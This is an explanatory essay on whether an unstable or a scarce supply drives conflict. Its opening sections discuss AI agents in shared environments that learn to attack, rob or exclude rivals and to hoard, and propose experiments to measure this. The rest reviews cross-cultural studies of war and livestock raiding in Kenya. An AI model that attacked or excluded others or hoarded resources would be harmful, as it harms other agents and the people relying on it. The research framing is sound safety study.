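# Environmental variance, scarcity and learned conflict in AI agents

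## How scarcity differs from variance and unpredictability

Artificial agents that share a supply of food, energy or money can learn to attack one another, to hoard, or to leave each other alone. The supply is one influence on what they learn, and both its average size and its stability could matter. Does an unstable supply lead agents to attack rivals or hoard more than a small one does? The question comes from anthropology, where *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (Ember and Ember, 2004) reports that unpredictable food disasters predict frequent warfare but chronic shortage does not.

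The designer of a training environment for AI agents can change the average supply of a resource and how much it fluctuates independently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on risks from interacting AI systems, argues that an agent's behaviour reflects the incentives of its training environment, and that competition for a limited resource could select for traits such as aggression and vengefulness. If low supply causes these traits, the designer can provide more. But if instability causes them, agents could still learn to fight in a generous environment with random droughts, and a designer who checked only the average supply would miss the problem. The same report recommends training environments that allow for rare, high-stakes situations. A sudden shortage is an obvious example, so training agents to be robust could also make them less peaceful.

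### Four supply streams

Imagine a patch that delivers food at every time step to a group of agents that needs 10 units a step. It could do so in any of these ways:

| Stream | Units delivered | Mean | Variance | Typical forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 every step | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Scarce | 5 every step | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin-toss | 20 or 0, by the toss of a fair coin | 10 | 100 | 10 |
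| Alternating | 20, 0, 20, 0 and so on | 10 | 100 | 0 |

Scarcity is a low average supply relative to need, and only the scarce stream has it. Variance measures how widely supply swings around its average. It is the mean of the squared distances from the average. In the coin-toss stream, every delivery is 10 above or below the average, so the variance is 10² = 100. The alternating stream has the same variance, because variance doesn't depend on the order in which deliveries arrive.

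Replacing the steady stream with the coin-toss stream is a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes supply more variable without changing its average. Formally, the new supply is the old supply plus a disturbance whose expected value is zero whatever the old supply was. Here the disturbance is +10 or −10 with equal chance. An experiment on variance needs this kind of change, but a designer can easily lower the average by mistake. For example, cancelling each delivery in the steady stream with probability one half gives the patch 10 or 0. The variance rises to 25, but the average drops to 5, so any extra fighting might come from shortage. The right comparison for that patch is the scarce stream.

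Variance also doesn't distinguish swings above the mean from swings below it. A patch that gives 5 units nine times in ten and 55 units once in ten averages 10 and has a variance of 225, more than double that of the coin-toss stream, yet it never leaves the group with nothing. If agents fight because patches are empty, they should fight less over this patch than in the coin-toss stream.

Unpredictability is the part of the variation that an agent cannot forecast from what it knows. Economists face the same distinction when they ask whether uncertainty causes recessions. What matters for decisions, Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2013), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, argue, is whether the economy has become less predictable, and a more variable economy need not be. They define the uncertainty of a quantity y, looking h steps ahead from time t, as

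U(h) = √ E[ (y(t+h) − E[y(t+h) | I(t)])² | I(t) ]

where I(t) is the information available at time t and E[… | I(t)] is the expected value given that information. In words: form the best forecast, subtract it from what happens, and take the typical size of the remainder. For the coin-toss stream the best forecast is always 10 and the error is always 10. For the alternating stream the forecast is exact and nothing remains. The total variance of 100 is the same in both, but in the coin-toss stream all of it is forecast error and in the alternating stream none of it is.

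The difference lies entirely in the order of deliveries. *Hidden dynamics of economic hardship* (DeJoseph, Walasek and colleagues, 2025), a study of hardship in families, separates distributional statistics, such as the mean and variance, from dynamic statistics, which depend on order. Shuffling the deliveries of the alternating stream leaves its mean and variance unchanged but removes the pattern the forecaster used to predict the next delivery.

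A supply can also be predictable for different reasons. *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables*, a cross-cultural study, uses "constancy" for conditions that are the same in every season and "contingency" for conditions that differ between seasons but repeat each year. The steady and scarce streams have constancy, while the alternating stream has contingency. Chronic scarcity includes both constant shortage and shortage that recurs on a known schedule, such as a yearly hungry season. A comparison between chronic scarcity and random disasters is therefore at least as much about unpredictability as about variance.

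Predictability also depends on the agent. An agent that remembers the last delivery can predict the next one in the alternating stream. An agent with no memory and no clock sees the same patch before a full delivery as before an empty one, so its best forecast is 10 and its error is 10, just as with the coin toss. This is called partial observability. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) explain in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that when two states look identical to an agent, it may behave identically in both even where the best actions differ. Cues can make events more predictable. Bernhardt, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) point out in *Life in fluctuating environments* that organisms can anticipate an erratic event if another event reliably precedes it, such as a rise in temperature before a drop in oxygen. If a light came on one step before every full delivery, the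 coin-toss stream would become predictable one step ahead, but not two.

### Agents that learn from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and the environment returns a new situation and a number called the reward. The reward might be 1 for each unit of food collected. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The policy often starts out random, and a learning algorithm keeps adjusting it towards actions that bring more reward. If the environment allows attacks and they tend to lead to more food, the agent can learn to attack without being programmed to.

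Later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The agent maximises its expected discounted return,

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards and γ, the discount factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and with γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. So the discount factor helps to decide whether driving off a rival now, for the sake of food later, is worth the steps it costs.

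The formula also shows that variance alone need not change an agent's expected return. With γ = 0.99, an agent that collected the whole steady stream forever would have a return of 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000, and its expected return from the coin-toss stream would be the same. The swings can change the behaviour of this kind of learner only if they change what its actions earn, for example because a hungry agent dies, or if they change how it learns.

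Training usually proceeds in episodes, which start afresh and end after a set number of steps or at some final event. An episode's length affects what an agent experiences as variable. *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* describes a biological parallel, in which correlations over months matter to the genetic adaptation of house flies, which pass through several generations in that time, but span only a small part of an elephant's development. If a simulated patch is rich in some episodes and poor in others but never changes within one, the agent experiences a constant environment in each episode and is uncertain only about whether that environment is rich or poor.

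In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. The simplest arrangement uses independent learners. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes each one as running a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treating the other agents as part of the environment. But the other agents keep changing as they learn, so an action that earned a reward earlier in training may stop earning one. Even with the steady food stream, an agent cannot fully predict how much food it will get, because a rival may reach the food first. The experimenter controls how predictable the supply is, but only indirectly controls how predictable each agent's share is.

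Much of the research places these learners in a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, often creates one: it is hard to keep anyone out, and each user's harvest reduces the stock. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a slightly wider definition for two players. Let R be each player's payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. When only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a dilemma if

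- R > P, so that both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S, so that cooperating together beats cooperating alone;
- 2R > T + S, so that cooperating together also beats taking turns at exploitation;
- and either T > R, which they call greed, or P > S, which they call fear.

Leibo and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0, which contains both greed and fear. No single step in a thousand-step simulation amounts to cooperating or defecting, so they treat cooperativeness as a graded property of a whole policy. The supply can affect all four payoffs, so a patch that creates a dilemma when it yields 5 units may not create one when it yields 500.

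### Counting aggression and hoarding

Aggression here means an action that disables, robs or excludes a rival, and does not imply anger. Different studies count different actions. In Gathering, a game in which scarcity increased aggression, Leibo and colleagues count how often agents fire a beam that can knock the other player out, and divide by the time during which both are in play. Without the division, an agent that had removed its rival would look peaceful because it had no one to shoot at. A count of shots includes misses, and a count of hits depends on skill as well as the tendency to attack. Either count can also rise because agents crowd around the last full patch and meet more often. Dividing by the number of meetings would correct for this.

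Hoarding is taking or holding more than current use requires, as protection against later shortage. An experimenter can measure the surplus directly by counting the units an agent holds beyond what it consumes. Showing that the surplus serves as protection requires a further check, such as whether the agent holds less once the supply becomes predictable. With the alternating stream, a group that needs 10 units a step has to carry over only 10 units from each full delivery. With the coin-toss stream, any given three steps have a one-in-eight chance of all being empty, and covering them takes 30 units. A larger store is therefore prudent with the coin-toss stream, but it involves conflict when it comes out of a stock that others need or when its owner drives them away from it.

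### Learned dispositions and present conditions

Suppose that agents trained on the coin-toss stream fight more than agents trained on the steady one. Training may have given them a disposition to fight that persists when conditions change, or they may be fighting because the patch is currently empty and they have learned to fight when patches are empty. Both behaviours are learned, but the difference matters to a designer because a disposition would persist in a well-supplied setting, whereas a response to empty patches would stop when the patches filled up.

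To tell a learned disposition from a response to current conditions, an experimenter can freeze the agents' policies so they stop learning, then put both groups on the steady stream. If the agents from the coin-toss stream still attack more, they have acquired a disposition. If the two groups now behave alike, the earlier difference was a response to conditions. Agents with memory need time to detect the change in supply, so their first steps after the move are poor evidence either way.

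Agents built on large language models need separate treatment because they act in an environment through repeated prompts, usually without any training in it. If such an agent raids a neighbour after a failed harvest, the harvest did not train it to do so, because its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did not change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes several ways AI behaviour can change, including training that adjusts parameters, learning from the contents of a prompt, and revision of the prompt itself. Models can also pick up human biases from human text and feedback. One bias that report mentions is the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss, which it says impedes negotiation. A model prompted about a famine might therefore just be reproducing what people have written about famines.

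Experiments with prompted models can therefore show how those models respond to a variable supply, or to a description of one, but not what an agent would learn from training with a variable supply. Testing that requires updating the agent's parameters on rewards from the environment.

### What would count as evidence

An experiment could train agents separately on each of the four streams, with everything else equal, and compare their rates of aggression or hoarding. The scarcity hypothesis predicts a higher rate on the scarce stream than on the steady one, and little or no effect from the swings. The variance hypothesis predicts a higher rate on the coin-toss stream than on the steady one. If agents on the alternating stream fight as much as those on the coin-toss stream, the swings alone are enough to raise the rate. If they are as calm as agents on the steady stream, unpredictability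 causes the higher rate on the coin-toss stream, provided that agents on the alternating stream can foresee the alternation.

Both hypotheses could be partly right, and which factor matters more would then depend on how severe each one is. There is no natural way to equate halving the average supply with adding a swing of 10 units, so an experimenter could make either look stronger by choosing a harsher version of it. A fair test would vary each over a range and also combine them, since swings may matter only when the average is close to what the group needs. For example, a group that needs 10 units would hardly be affected by a supply that moves between 90 and 110, even though that supply has the same variance as the coin-toss stream.

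Some results would favour neither hypothesis. Aggression might be equally common on all four streams, or might fall when supply becomes variable because agents do better by sharing. It might also depend on something else that changed along with the supply, such as a reward for outdoing rivals. Fighting would be harder to classify if it broke out only on empty steps and was equally common on the coin-toss and alternating streams. The variance would have caused it, but through brief shortages that don't show up in the average. If an experiment changes the average and the variance together, as randomly cancelling deliveries does, its results cannot distinguish between the hypotheses.

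## The 1992 study of war and food disasters

The claim that food disasters are a better predictor of war than chronic shortage comes from Carol Ember, of Hunter College in New York, and Melvin Ember, of the Human Relations Area Files, an organisation that indexes ethnographies (written accounts of how particular peoples live). In *Resource Unpredictability, Mistrust, and War*, Ember and Ember (1992) concluded that people may go to war mostly out of fear of nature. Fear of others also plays a part, and they suggested that it comes partly from the fear of nature. In 2004 they revisited the results and drew foreign policy advice from them.

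### The sample and the measure of war

The Embers used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a list of 186 largely preindustrial societies that Murdock and White published in 1969. It includes both small bands of hunter-gatherers and agrarian states. *Valuing thinness or fatness in women*, a later study by Ember, Ember and colleagues that reused the food codes, explains that the sample's designers divided the world into culture areas and took one society from each, so that few cases would share a history. Each society stands for one place at one time, and the ratings cover the period from 15 years before that date to 10 years after it. *Ethnocentrism and Xenophobia* (Cashdan 2001), which also used the Embers' ratings, puts the date for most societies in the early to middle twentieth century.

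Cashdan also quotes their definition of war as socially organised armed combat between members of different territorial units. A territorial unit can be a single village, so a raid on the next village counts as war even if both villages share a language. This matters because the band or village was the largest political unit in about half the societies known to anthropology.

Ethnographers seldom supply statistics on violence, so coders have to turn descriptions into ranks. For example, a society where murder is "practically unheard of" ranks lower for violence than one where it is "not uncommon". Two coders rated each society independently, and Ember and Ember kept only the ratings on which the two were initially close. The coders who rated homicide for the same project did not know the hypotheses, which reduces the risk that their expectations biased the ratings.

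The scale for war frequency has five points: war is absent or rare (1), happens once every 3 to 10 years (2), every two years or so (3), every year in a particular season (4), or almost constantly (5). Coders could also choose values in between. Among societies that no outside power had pacified, Ember and Ember report that fewer than 10 percent had little or no war, about 9 percent scored 2, another 9 percent scored 3, and more than 70 percent fought every year or almost constantly. Comparing societies with and without war was impractical, so they asked why some societies fight more often than others, hoping that the answer would also suggest why people fight at all.

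The Embers generally left out pacified societies, where an outside power, usually a colonial one, had suppressed war. People there might face every condition that leads to war and still not fight, so including them could have hidden a real connection between disasters and war. The exclusion is sensible, but it depends on knowing which societies were pacified. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, lists the difficulty of assessing pacification among the reasons scholars disagree about how common war was among small foraging societies. The Embers' codebook also lets a coder infer that a society was unpacified if it fought often. This rule could keep a warlike society of uncertain status in the analysis, but not a peaceful one. That wouldn't create a link with disasters by itself, but it further reduces the number of peaceful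 cases.

### Three codes for food shortage

The Embers rated three kinds of food problem. Threat of natural disasters covers droughts, floods and pests that destroy food at irregular intervals. Threat of famine covers hunger so severe that many people die or a substantial part of the society has to move. The third code is for chronic scarcity, whether constant or seasonal. Ember and colleagues give the scales in short form:

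| Score | Threat of disasters or of famine | Chronic scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low or rare | Low or rare |
| 2 | No severe event in the 25 years, but an ever-present threat | Some hungry times during the year |
| 3 | One severe event | Some people usually lack enough to eat |
| 4 | More than one severe event | Most people usually lack enough to eat |

The chronic and disaster scales differ most clearly in whether people could see the shortage coming. The chronic scale does not measure average supply, since a society with a hungry season every year scores 2 even though its food supply swings widely and may be ample over the whole year. Such a society resembles the alternating stream more than the scarce one, among the four imaginary food streams described earlier. Only scores of 3 and 4 describe something like the scarce stream. The disaster scale counts severe events but ignores how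 much food each one destroyed, so it does not measure variance.

For example, suppose a people normally gets 100 units of food a month. If a drought destroys all the food in one year out of 25, the monthly average is 96 and the variance is 384. If instead a hungry season cuts supply to 50 for three months of every year, the average is 87.5 and the variance is about 469. The hungry season gives a lower average and a higher variance, yet on the Embers' account the people who face the drought should fight more. If they did, neither the average nor the variance could explain it. The explanation would have to be that the drought is unpredictable or that it is more severe, since a year without food kills people and three months on half rations may not.

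### What predicted frequent war

In the first of two steps, Ember and Ember tested each possible cause alone using Spearman's rho. This measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They looked for a rho of at least .30 that was also statistically significant, and most of the possible causes did not meet that standard. None of 21 measures of harsh child-rearing was significantly related to war, which counts against the theory that frustrated children become warlike adults. Foragers fought a little less often than farmers and herders, but apparently only because they scored lower on the two predictors that remained after the analysis.

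Those two were the threat of natural disasters and "socialization for mistrust", in which parents teach children to be wary of others, for example by telling them not to visit neighbours or warning them about witches. In nonstate societies, which have at most one level of administration above the community, the threat of disasters correlated with war frequency (rho = .71). That is a very strong correlation for ratings drawn from ethnographers' descriptions.

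The second step was a multiple regression, which estimates what each predictor contributes while holding the other constant. The standardized coefficient was .591 for disasters and .296 for mistrust, so when the disaster measure rises by one standard deviation, predicted war frequency rises by .591 of a standard deviation. Together, the two predictors explained 50 percent of the variance in war frequency between societies in the whole sample and 67 percent in nonstate societies. In a separate regression, chronic scarcity was not a significant predictor.

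Ember and Ember offer two reasons why disasters predict war better in nonstate societies than in states. States depend on resources besides food, and threats to those may also lead to war. States are also more likely to have ways of moving surplus food from unaffected areas to stricken ones, which makes a drought less dangerous.

### Remembered disasters

War did not become steadily more frequent as the threat of disasters increased. Ember and Ember found that societies with a memory of unpredictable shortages, but no actual shortage in the 25 years, fought very frequently, just like societies that disasters had recently struck. Because any threat seemed to be enough, they merged the scores above 1 into a single category, "some threat", and compared it with "no threat". Both the rho of .71 and the coefficient of .591 come from this two-way split.

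The threshold is the study's best evidence that fear of the future matters. People who are starving now might raid their neighbours for food, but the societies with only a remembered threat had gone at least 15 years without a disaster by the date the sample assigns them. If they fought as often as the others, present hunger can't be the main reason for the fighting.

The same pattern could have other causes. A drought 30 years ago could have started a war that continued because of revenge rather than fear of another drought. The war scale also has a ceiling. If one disaster is enough to push a society into fighting every year, further disasters can barely raise its score, so the effect will look like a threshold even if they make the wars longer or bloodier. A count of deaths or days spent fighting might have shown a gradual increase. Reporting may also matter, because a society scores 2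 for disasters only if its ethnographer reported an ever-present threat, and an ethnographer who paid close attention to what people feared may also have written more about their enemies.

### War as insurance

Ember and Ember infer from the threshold, and from the finding that chronic scarcity does not predict war, that people fight ahead of time to cushion disasters they expect but cannot predict or prevent. Later formal models describe when such insurance would be worthwhile. As evidence, the Embers report that in almost all their cases the victors took land or other resources from the defeated, even when the victors had no resource problems at the time. Foragers also took hunting territory. On this account, aggression is a way of hoarding, because the winners hold land they do not yet need.

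The behaviour of winners is weaker evidence for the insurance theory than it looks. If almost all victors take resources, then victors in societies with no threat of disasters must usually take them too, and they can't be insuring against disasters. To support the theory, the data would have to show that victors in threatened societies take more, or take more of what a drought would make scarce. A group may also drive its enemies away for other reasons, then occupy their land simply because it is empty. Basava's review of the motives ethnographers recorded for wars of extermination mentions a wish to stop the enemy from returning for revenge and a fear that a growing neighbour would press on the group's own territory.

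Ember and Ember suggest two reasons why chronic scarcity would not have the same effect. It may be less deadly than a disaster, and people who know the hungry months are coming can prepare for them emotionally. If deadliness is what matters, a catastrophe that everyone foresaw would also lead to war, but it might not if what matters is unpredictability. Small random shortages could lead to war only if unpredictability is what matters. The 1992 codes can't show which explanation is right, because the disasters they record are both deadlier and harder to predict than a hungry season.

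The insurance theory also implies that people with some other protection, such as stored food, should have less reason to fight. Ember and colleagues found that storage changes how the threat of disasters relates to the body shape that a society prefers in women. In 17 societies with little or no storage, a higher threat went with a lower value on fatness (rho = −.56), perhaps because thinner people need less food. In societies with more storage, the threat made no difference. This finding is weak evidence about war, but the same comparison would test the insurance theory directly. If the theory is right, disasters should predict war mainly where people have small stores.

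Outside help should work in the same way. Ember and Ember argue that a worldwide assurance of disaster relief, given in advance, would reduce the risk of war by reducing fear, though droughts would continue. If people fight to protect themselves against future shortages, a promise of relief they trusted would help even in good years, whereas if they fight because they are hungry, relief would help only when it arrived.

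### Mistrust and folktales

Mistrust is the other part of the Embers' explanation. People who expect disaster may come to see their neighbours as a threat, and people who mistrust their neighbours may attack first. But war could also cause mistrust, because parents in a society often at war have good reason to teach their children to be wary.

Ember and Ember address this problem for another trait, the encouragement of aggression in boys. This was also associated with frequent war, but they concluded that it was a result of war, because pacified societies encouraged aggression less than unpacified ones did, and those pacified early encouraged it less than those pacified later. This suggests that parents encourage aggression less once wars end. The same comparison would be useful for mistrust. If pacified societies also taught less mistrust, it would look more like a result of war, and its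 coefficient of .296 would no longer be evidence that mistrust causes war.

Some evidence counts against the idea that fear of nature leads to fear of others. Cashdan compared the Embers' famine ratings with other researchers' ratings of loyalty to one's own ethnic group and hostility to outsiders. Threat of famine was associated with greater loyalty (rho = .39 on one of two loyalty measures, and .58 among unpacified societies only), but not with greater hostility. Chronic food problems had no relationship with loyalty. Cashdan also cites an account of famines in Kenya in which hostility between groups increased when cattle died of disease, but groups made peace, traded more and shared across ethnic lines when the grain crop failed. So unpredictable shortage can also bring groups closer together. These findings only partly conflict with the Embers' argument, because the hostility ratings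 concern other societies or ethnic groups, while children who learn not to visit the neighbours are learning to mistrust people much closer to home.

Ember and Ember discuss Cohen's 1990 study of folktales, which concerns fear more directly. Cohen found that unprovoked, "capricious" aggression was more likely to appear in the tales of societies with unpredictable food shortages. The same tales hardly mentioned natural disasters. The Embers suggest that disasters are too frightening for people to face consciously, so storytellers give nature's capriciousness to their characters instead.

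This is weaker evidence than it might seem. Cohen used the Embers' disaster ratings, so any error in those ratings affects both studies. Societies that suffer disasters also fight more, and frequent raids alone could put unprovoked aggression into their folktales. The appeal to denial is also too flexible, because tales full of droughts would have looked like evidence of fear as well.

### How firm the numbers are

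Some of the statistical worries are minor. The Embers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. They also chose where to split the four-point disaster scale after seeing the data, and picking the best of the three possible splits tends to exaggerate the result. But the p-value for disasters was below .001, and doubling it for the second tail and multiplying by three for the splits still leaves it below .006. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the coefficient of .591 is probably somewhat too high. The evidence for mistrust is weaker, because its one-tailed p-value was below .025, which corresponds to the usual two-tailed limit of .05. A new sample with the split fixed in advance would be a better check, and Carol Ember later ran a regional test in eastern Africa.

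The null result for chronic scarcity deserves more suspicion because the contrast between predictable and unpredictable shortage depends on it. A predictor can fail to reach significance because it has no effect or because there are too few cases to detect one. Chronic scarcity seems to be harder to rate than disasters. In one group of 24 societies that Ember and colleagues took from the 186, they had usable ratings of disasters for 20, of famine for 17 and of chronic scarcity for only 14. Although one coefficient was significant and the other was not, showing that unpredictable shortage matters more requires testing the difference between them.

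The war scale is ordinal, so its numbers show only rank order, but a regression treats the steps between them as equal. Moving from a war every five years to a war every two years counts as much as moving from seasonal war to constant war. Since fewer than a tenth of the unpacified societies had little or no war, the results mostly concern why people fight every year rather than every few years, and may not explain how a society stays at peace.

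### Whether disasters cause the wars

War can cause hunger, since armies burn crops and farmers abandon dangerous fields. This reverse causation is a serious problem for the famine code but a smaller one for the disaster code, because raids do not cause droughts. Disasters were the stronger predictor, which helps the Embers' case. Reverse causation could still affect the disaster code where fighting had already weakened a society so much that an ordinary dry year destroyed its food supply.

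Shared geography is harder to rule out. *Neighbours and relatives*, a paper on testing causal hypotheses about culture, notes that nearby cultures tend to have similar environments and inherited traits, and finds that this can often explain correlations that researchers had interpreted as causal. Sampling one society from each culture area reduces the problem but does not remove it, because adjoining areas can share both an erratic climate and a tradition of raiding.

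The Embers' final regression has only two predictors, so omitted variables could also bias its results. For example, people in places with irregular rain might tend to keep livestock, which is easy to steal. Disasters would then predict raids even if nobody raided to insure against the next drought. *Farming and Fighting*, which reanalyses war in the same sample, reports that denser populations have less war and that earlier studies missed this because they omitted relevant variables. Experiments avoid this problem, and those in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans* do link environmental unpredictability to stronger solidarity within groups and better-coordinated collective action.

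Even if disasters do cause war, the study does not separate variance from scarcity. Droughts, floods and pests only take food away, so, like the randomly cancelled deliveries described earlier, they make the supply more variable and also lower its average. The effect on the average may well be small, since losing one harvest in 25 lowers it by 4 percent. If a low average were enough to cause war, constant hunger should also have predicted war. The chronic code did not predict war, but it combines constant hunger with hungry seasons, so this result doesn't show that constant hunger has no effect.

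A better comparison would be between societies that lost the same share of their food over the 25 years, some in predictable hungry seasons and others in unpredictable droughts. The worst months would have to be equally bad in both groups; otherwise, deadliness could again explain any difference between them. Ratings that count disasters don't measure the share of food lost or how bad the worst months were.

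## Later tests in eastern Africa and elsewhere

Carol Ember tested the 1992 result again in eastern Africa, where food shortages and violence are both common. In a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Ember described two kinds of study. One compared about 40 cultures using ethnographies, and the other matched news reports of livestock raids in north-western Kenya with NASA's rainfall data. Comparing cultures tests, as the 1992 study did, whether societies under a greater threat of disaster fight more often. Following one people through wet and dry months shows how they respond to a drought, but not how a long history of droughts has shaped them.

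### Forty cultures in one region

Studying a single region partly avoids the problem of shared geography, because differences between distant parts of the world can't produce the correlation. Neighbouring peoples can still resemble each other, so Ember's team dropped some neighbouring societies from the nonstate sample, choosing at random where it could. This made little difference to the results. The team kept neighbouring states because it had so few states.

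The coders reused the 1992 scales for war, famine and natural disasters, so any fault in those scales carries over. They split the scale for chronic scarcity, which had mixed constant hunger with yearly hungry seasons, because a society where people usually lacked food might also have a hungry season. They scored each society separately for seasonal scarcity (absent or present) and nonseasonal scarcity (absent, moderate or high), so the new codes could show whether only one kind of scarcity goes with war.

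Unpredictable food problems were again associated with frequent war in nonstate societies. In states, almost all the relationships were reversed. Ember and Ember had given reasons to expect a weaker link in states, such as their ability to move surplus food to stricken areas, but those reasons don't explain a reversal. To make war rarer, disasters would have to deprive a state of something it needs to fight, perhaps the grain that feeds its army. A handful of unusual cases could also have produced the reversal, because the sample included so few states.

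The team also tested the insurance theory's prediction that victors from societies with food problems take more from the people they defeat. The coders rated how often victors took land, movable property such as animals and food, and captives. Ember reports that these results were less clear than those for war frequency. Because the ratings didn't measure how much victors took, the team could have missed a real difference. Still, they did not find the clear pattern that the theory predicts.

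Results for atrocities, such as torture and the killing of noncombatants, were also mixed. States were more likely than nonstate societies to commit them, but Ember's team had not planned this analysis in advance. *The cultural evolution of warfare practices* (Basava, 2022) found no clear relationship between social complexity and indiscriminate killing in a global sample. The difference may therefore be specific to eastern Africa, or to the acts the team counted.

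### Disasters that spare the food supply

Ember and Ember attributed war partly to fear of nature. Earthquakes and storms also frighten people, and an earthquake is at least as hard to foresee as a drought, but they usually don't destroy food. Preliminary results from 2024 cover a worldwide sample of 132 nonindustrial societies. Among the nonstate societies, hazards that destroy food were associated with more war, while hazards such as storms and earthquakes were associated with less.

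If these results hold up, a general fear of nature explains war poorly, and unpredictability alone is not enough to cause it. The insurance theory does better, because a neighbour's land can feed people after a drought but won't protect them from the next earthquake. The risk of war seems to depend on whether a disaster threatens something that people can take from one another.

### Raids in wet years and dry years

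Herders in northern Kenya live with scarce and erratic rain, and young men there have long raided other groups for livestock. *Of Rain and Raids* (Witsenburg and Adano, 2009) found that raiding in Marsabit district was more violent in wet periods, when pasture and water were plentiful. *Climate change, violent conflict and local institutions in Kenya's drylands* (Adano, Dietz and colleagues, 2012) gives yearly averages from government archives for 1929 to 1999. The last column of the table below divides the average number of deaths by the average number of incidents.

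| Type of year | Conflict incidents | People killed | Killed per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 7.6 | 23.5 | 3.1 |
| Year after a drought | 5.5 | 23.4 | 4.3 |
| Average | 6.2 | 40.1 | 6.5 |
| Wet | 6.5 | 50.1 | 7.7 |

In Marsabit, wet years had slightly fewer incidents than drought years but more than twice as many deaths, so the average fight killed more people. Drought years were therefore the most violent by number of incidents but relatively peaceful by number of deaths. The figures also don't show that people put off fighting until a drought ends, because the years after droughts had the fewest incidents and about as few deaths as the drought years.

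Violent raids between 1950 and 1994 also varied by season, becoming more common in both rainy seasons and less common in the dry season from July to September. Herders explained that after rain, the animals are strong enough for a long trek home, there is water along the way, thicker vegetation hides the raiders, and the rain washes away their tracks. Families also have young men to spare. In a drought, herding takes all the available labour, and groups that had been fighting usually make peace so that they can share wells and pasture.

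Adano and colleagues describe the raiders as young, strong, certainly not among the poorest, and eager to win a reputation for bravery. A raid in a good year could still be insurance against the next drought, but opportunity and status explain the timing at least as well.

In neighbouring Turkana district the pattern was the reverse. *Dangerous Geography* (Adem, Ember and colleagues, 2012) summarises an earlier analysis by Ember and others of news reports from 1998 to 2009. Livestock violence involving the Turkana was higher in dry months, drier years, and months that were drier than expected. A public atlas of replications lists the Turkana analysis as a failed replication of Witsenburg and Adano.

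The finding about unexpectedly dry months comes closest to testing unpredictability. But such months bring both less rain and an unpleasant surprise, and either could lead to violence. To isolate the effect of the surprise, an analyst would have to compare months with the same rainfall, some normal for the time of year and some unusually dry.

News reports are also an uneven record. Adem and colleagues found no reports of raids between Turkana groups, though ethnographers know that these happen. Adem and colleagues suspect that journalists miss smaller incidents. If journalists visit a district more often during a drought, dry months will look more violent than they are. The Marsabit archives have a similar gap, since the data on killings cover only violence between ethnic groups.

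### Raids from hunger and raids for gain

The Marsabit and Turkana studies covered different peoples, periods and kinds of record, and any of these differences could explain why they disagree. In *Rain and Raids Revisited*, Ember, Skoggard and colleagues (2014) returned to the Marsabit area, using rainfall and conflict data for 1998 to 2009 to study six ethnic groups separately. The groups differed somewhat, but for most of them intense violence was more common in drier times. The location alone therefore can't explain the disagreement. Either the pattern changed after the years covered by the archives, or the archives and the newer conflict database recorded different events.

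The reasons for raiding also differ between groups. CELEP's *Pastoral raiding and violent conflict in NW Kenya* summarises interviews and group discussions held between 2008 and 2011 with 376 Turkana and Pokot herders and other informants. Hunger and drought were critical motives for the Turkana, while the Pokot raided mainly to increase their wealth and pay dowries. Someone who wants cattle for a dowry can wait for the rains, when the animals are fat and tracks wash away, but a hungry family can't. The fighting between the Pokot and the Samburu from 2004 to 2013 fits this distinction to some extent, because the more severe of the 129 recorded incidents came in periods of heavier rain. However, politicians who wanted land may have contributed as much to the fighting as raiders who wanted livestock.

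Both patterns can also occur in the same households. Jensen, Lopez-Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Weathering Conflict*, followed 1,586 herding households in Marsabit and in Borana, across the border in Ethiopia, with data from 40 seasons. They used satellite images to measure how green the pasture was and compared each season with the historical record for the same region and time of year. The greenest fifth of seasons counted as abundant and the least green fifth as scarce. They tested whether a household was more likely to lose animals to raiders after a scarce or abundant season than after a normal one. Because they compared each household with itself, lasting differences between households, such as living near a hostile border, can't produce the result.

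| Unusual pasture | When raiders struck | Chance of a loss after normal pasture | Chance after unusual pasture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce dry season | Same season | 0.362% | 0.768% |
| Abundant dry season | Next rainy season | 0.715% | 1.57% |
| Abundant rainy season | Next dry season | 0.499% | 0.089% |

Scarce pasture in a rainy season had no significant effect. Jensen and colleagues conclude that people raid in poor dry seasons because they are competing to survive, and in rainy seasons after good pasture because raiding brings greater gains. Schilling and colleagues had similarly proposed in 2011 that herders normally raid around the rains, but that once shortage passes a threshold, they raid despite the poor conditions to gain control of water and pasture.

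The study did not compare more and less variable places, but its results suggest how variance might affect raiding. Both unusually poor and unusually rich dry seasons led to more raiding. If dry-season pasture varied more around the same average, both would be more common, so raiding should increase overall. The same change in rainy-season pasture might reduce raiding, because scarce rainy seasons had no clear effect and abundant ones made the following dry season much more peaceful. The effect of variance could therefore depend on which season's pasture varies, and a single figure for the whole year would hide this.

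The study provides less evidence about unpredictability. Jensen and colleagues measured these shocks against what was normal for the season, so herders could not have predicted them from the time of year. But there were no equally large, foreseeable changes to compare them with, so the effect may come from the size of the shocks rather than their unpredictability.

### Promised relief and relief on arrival

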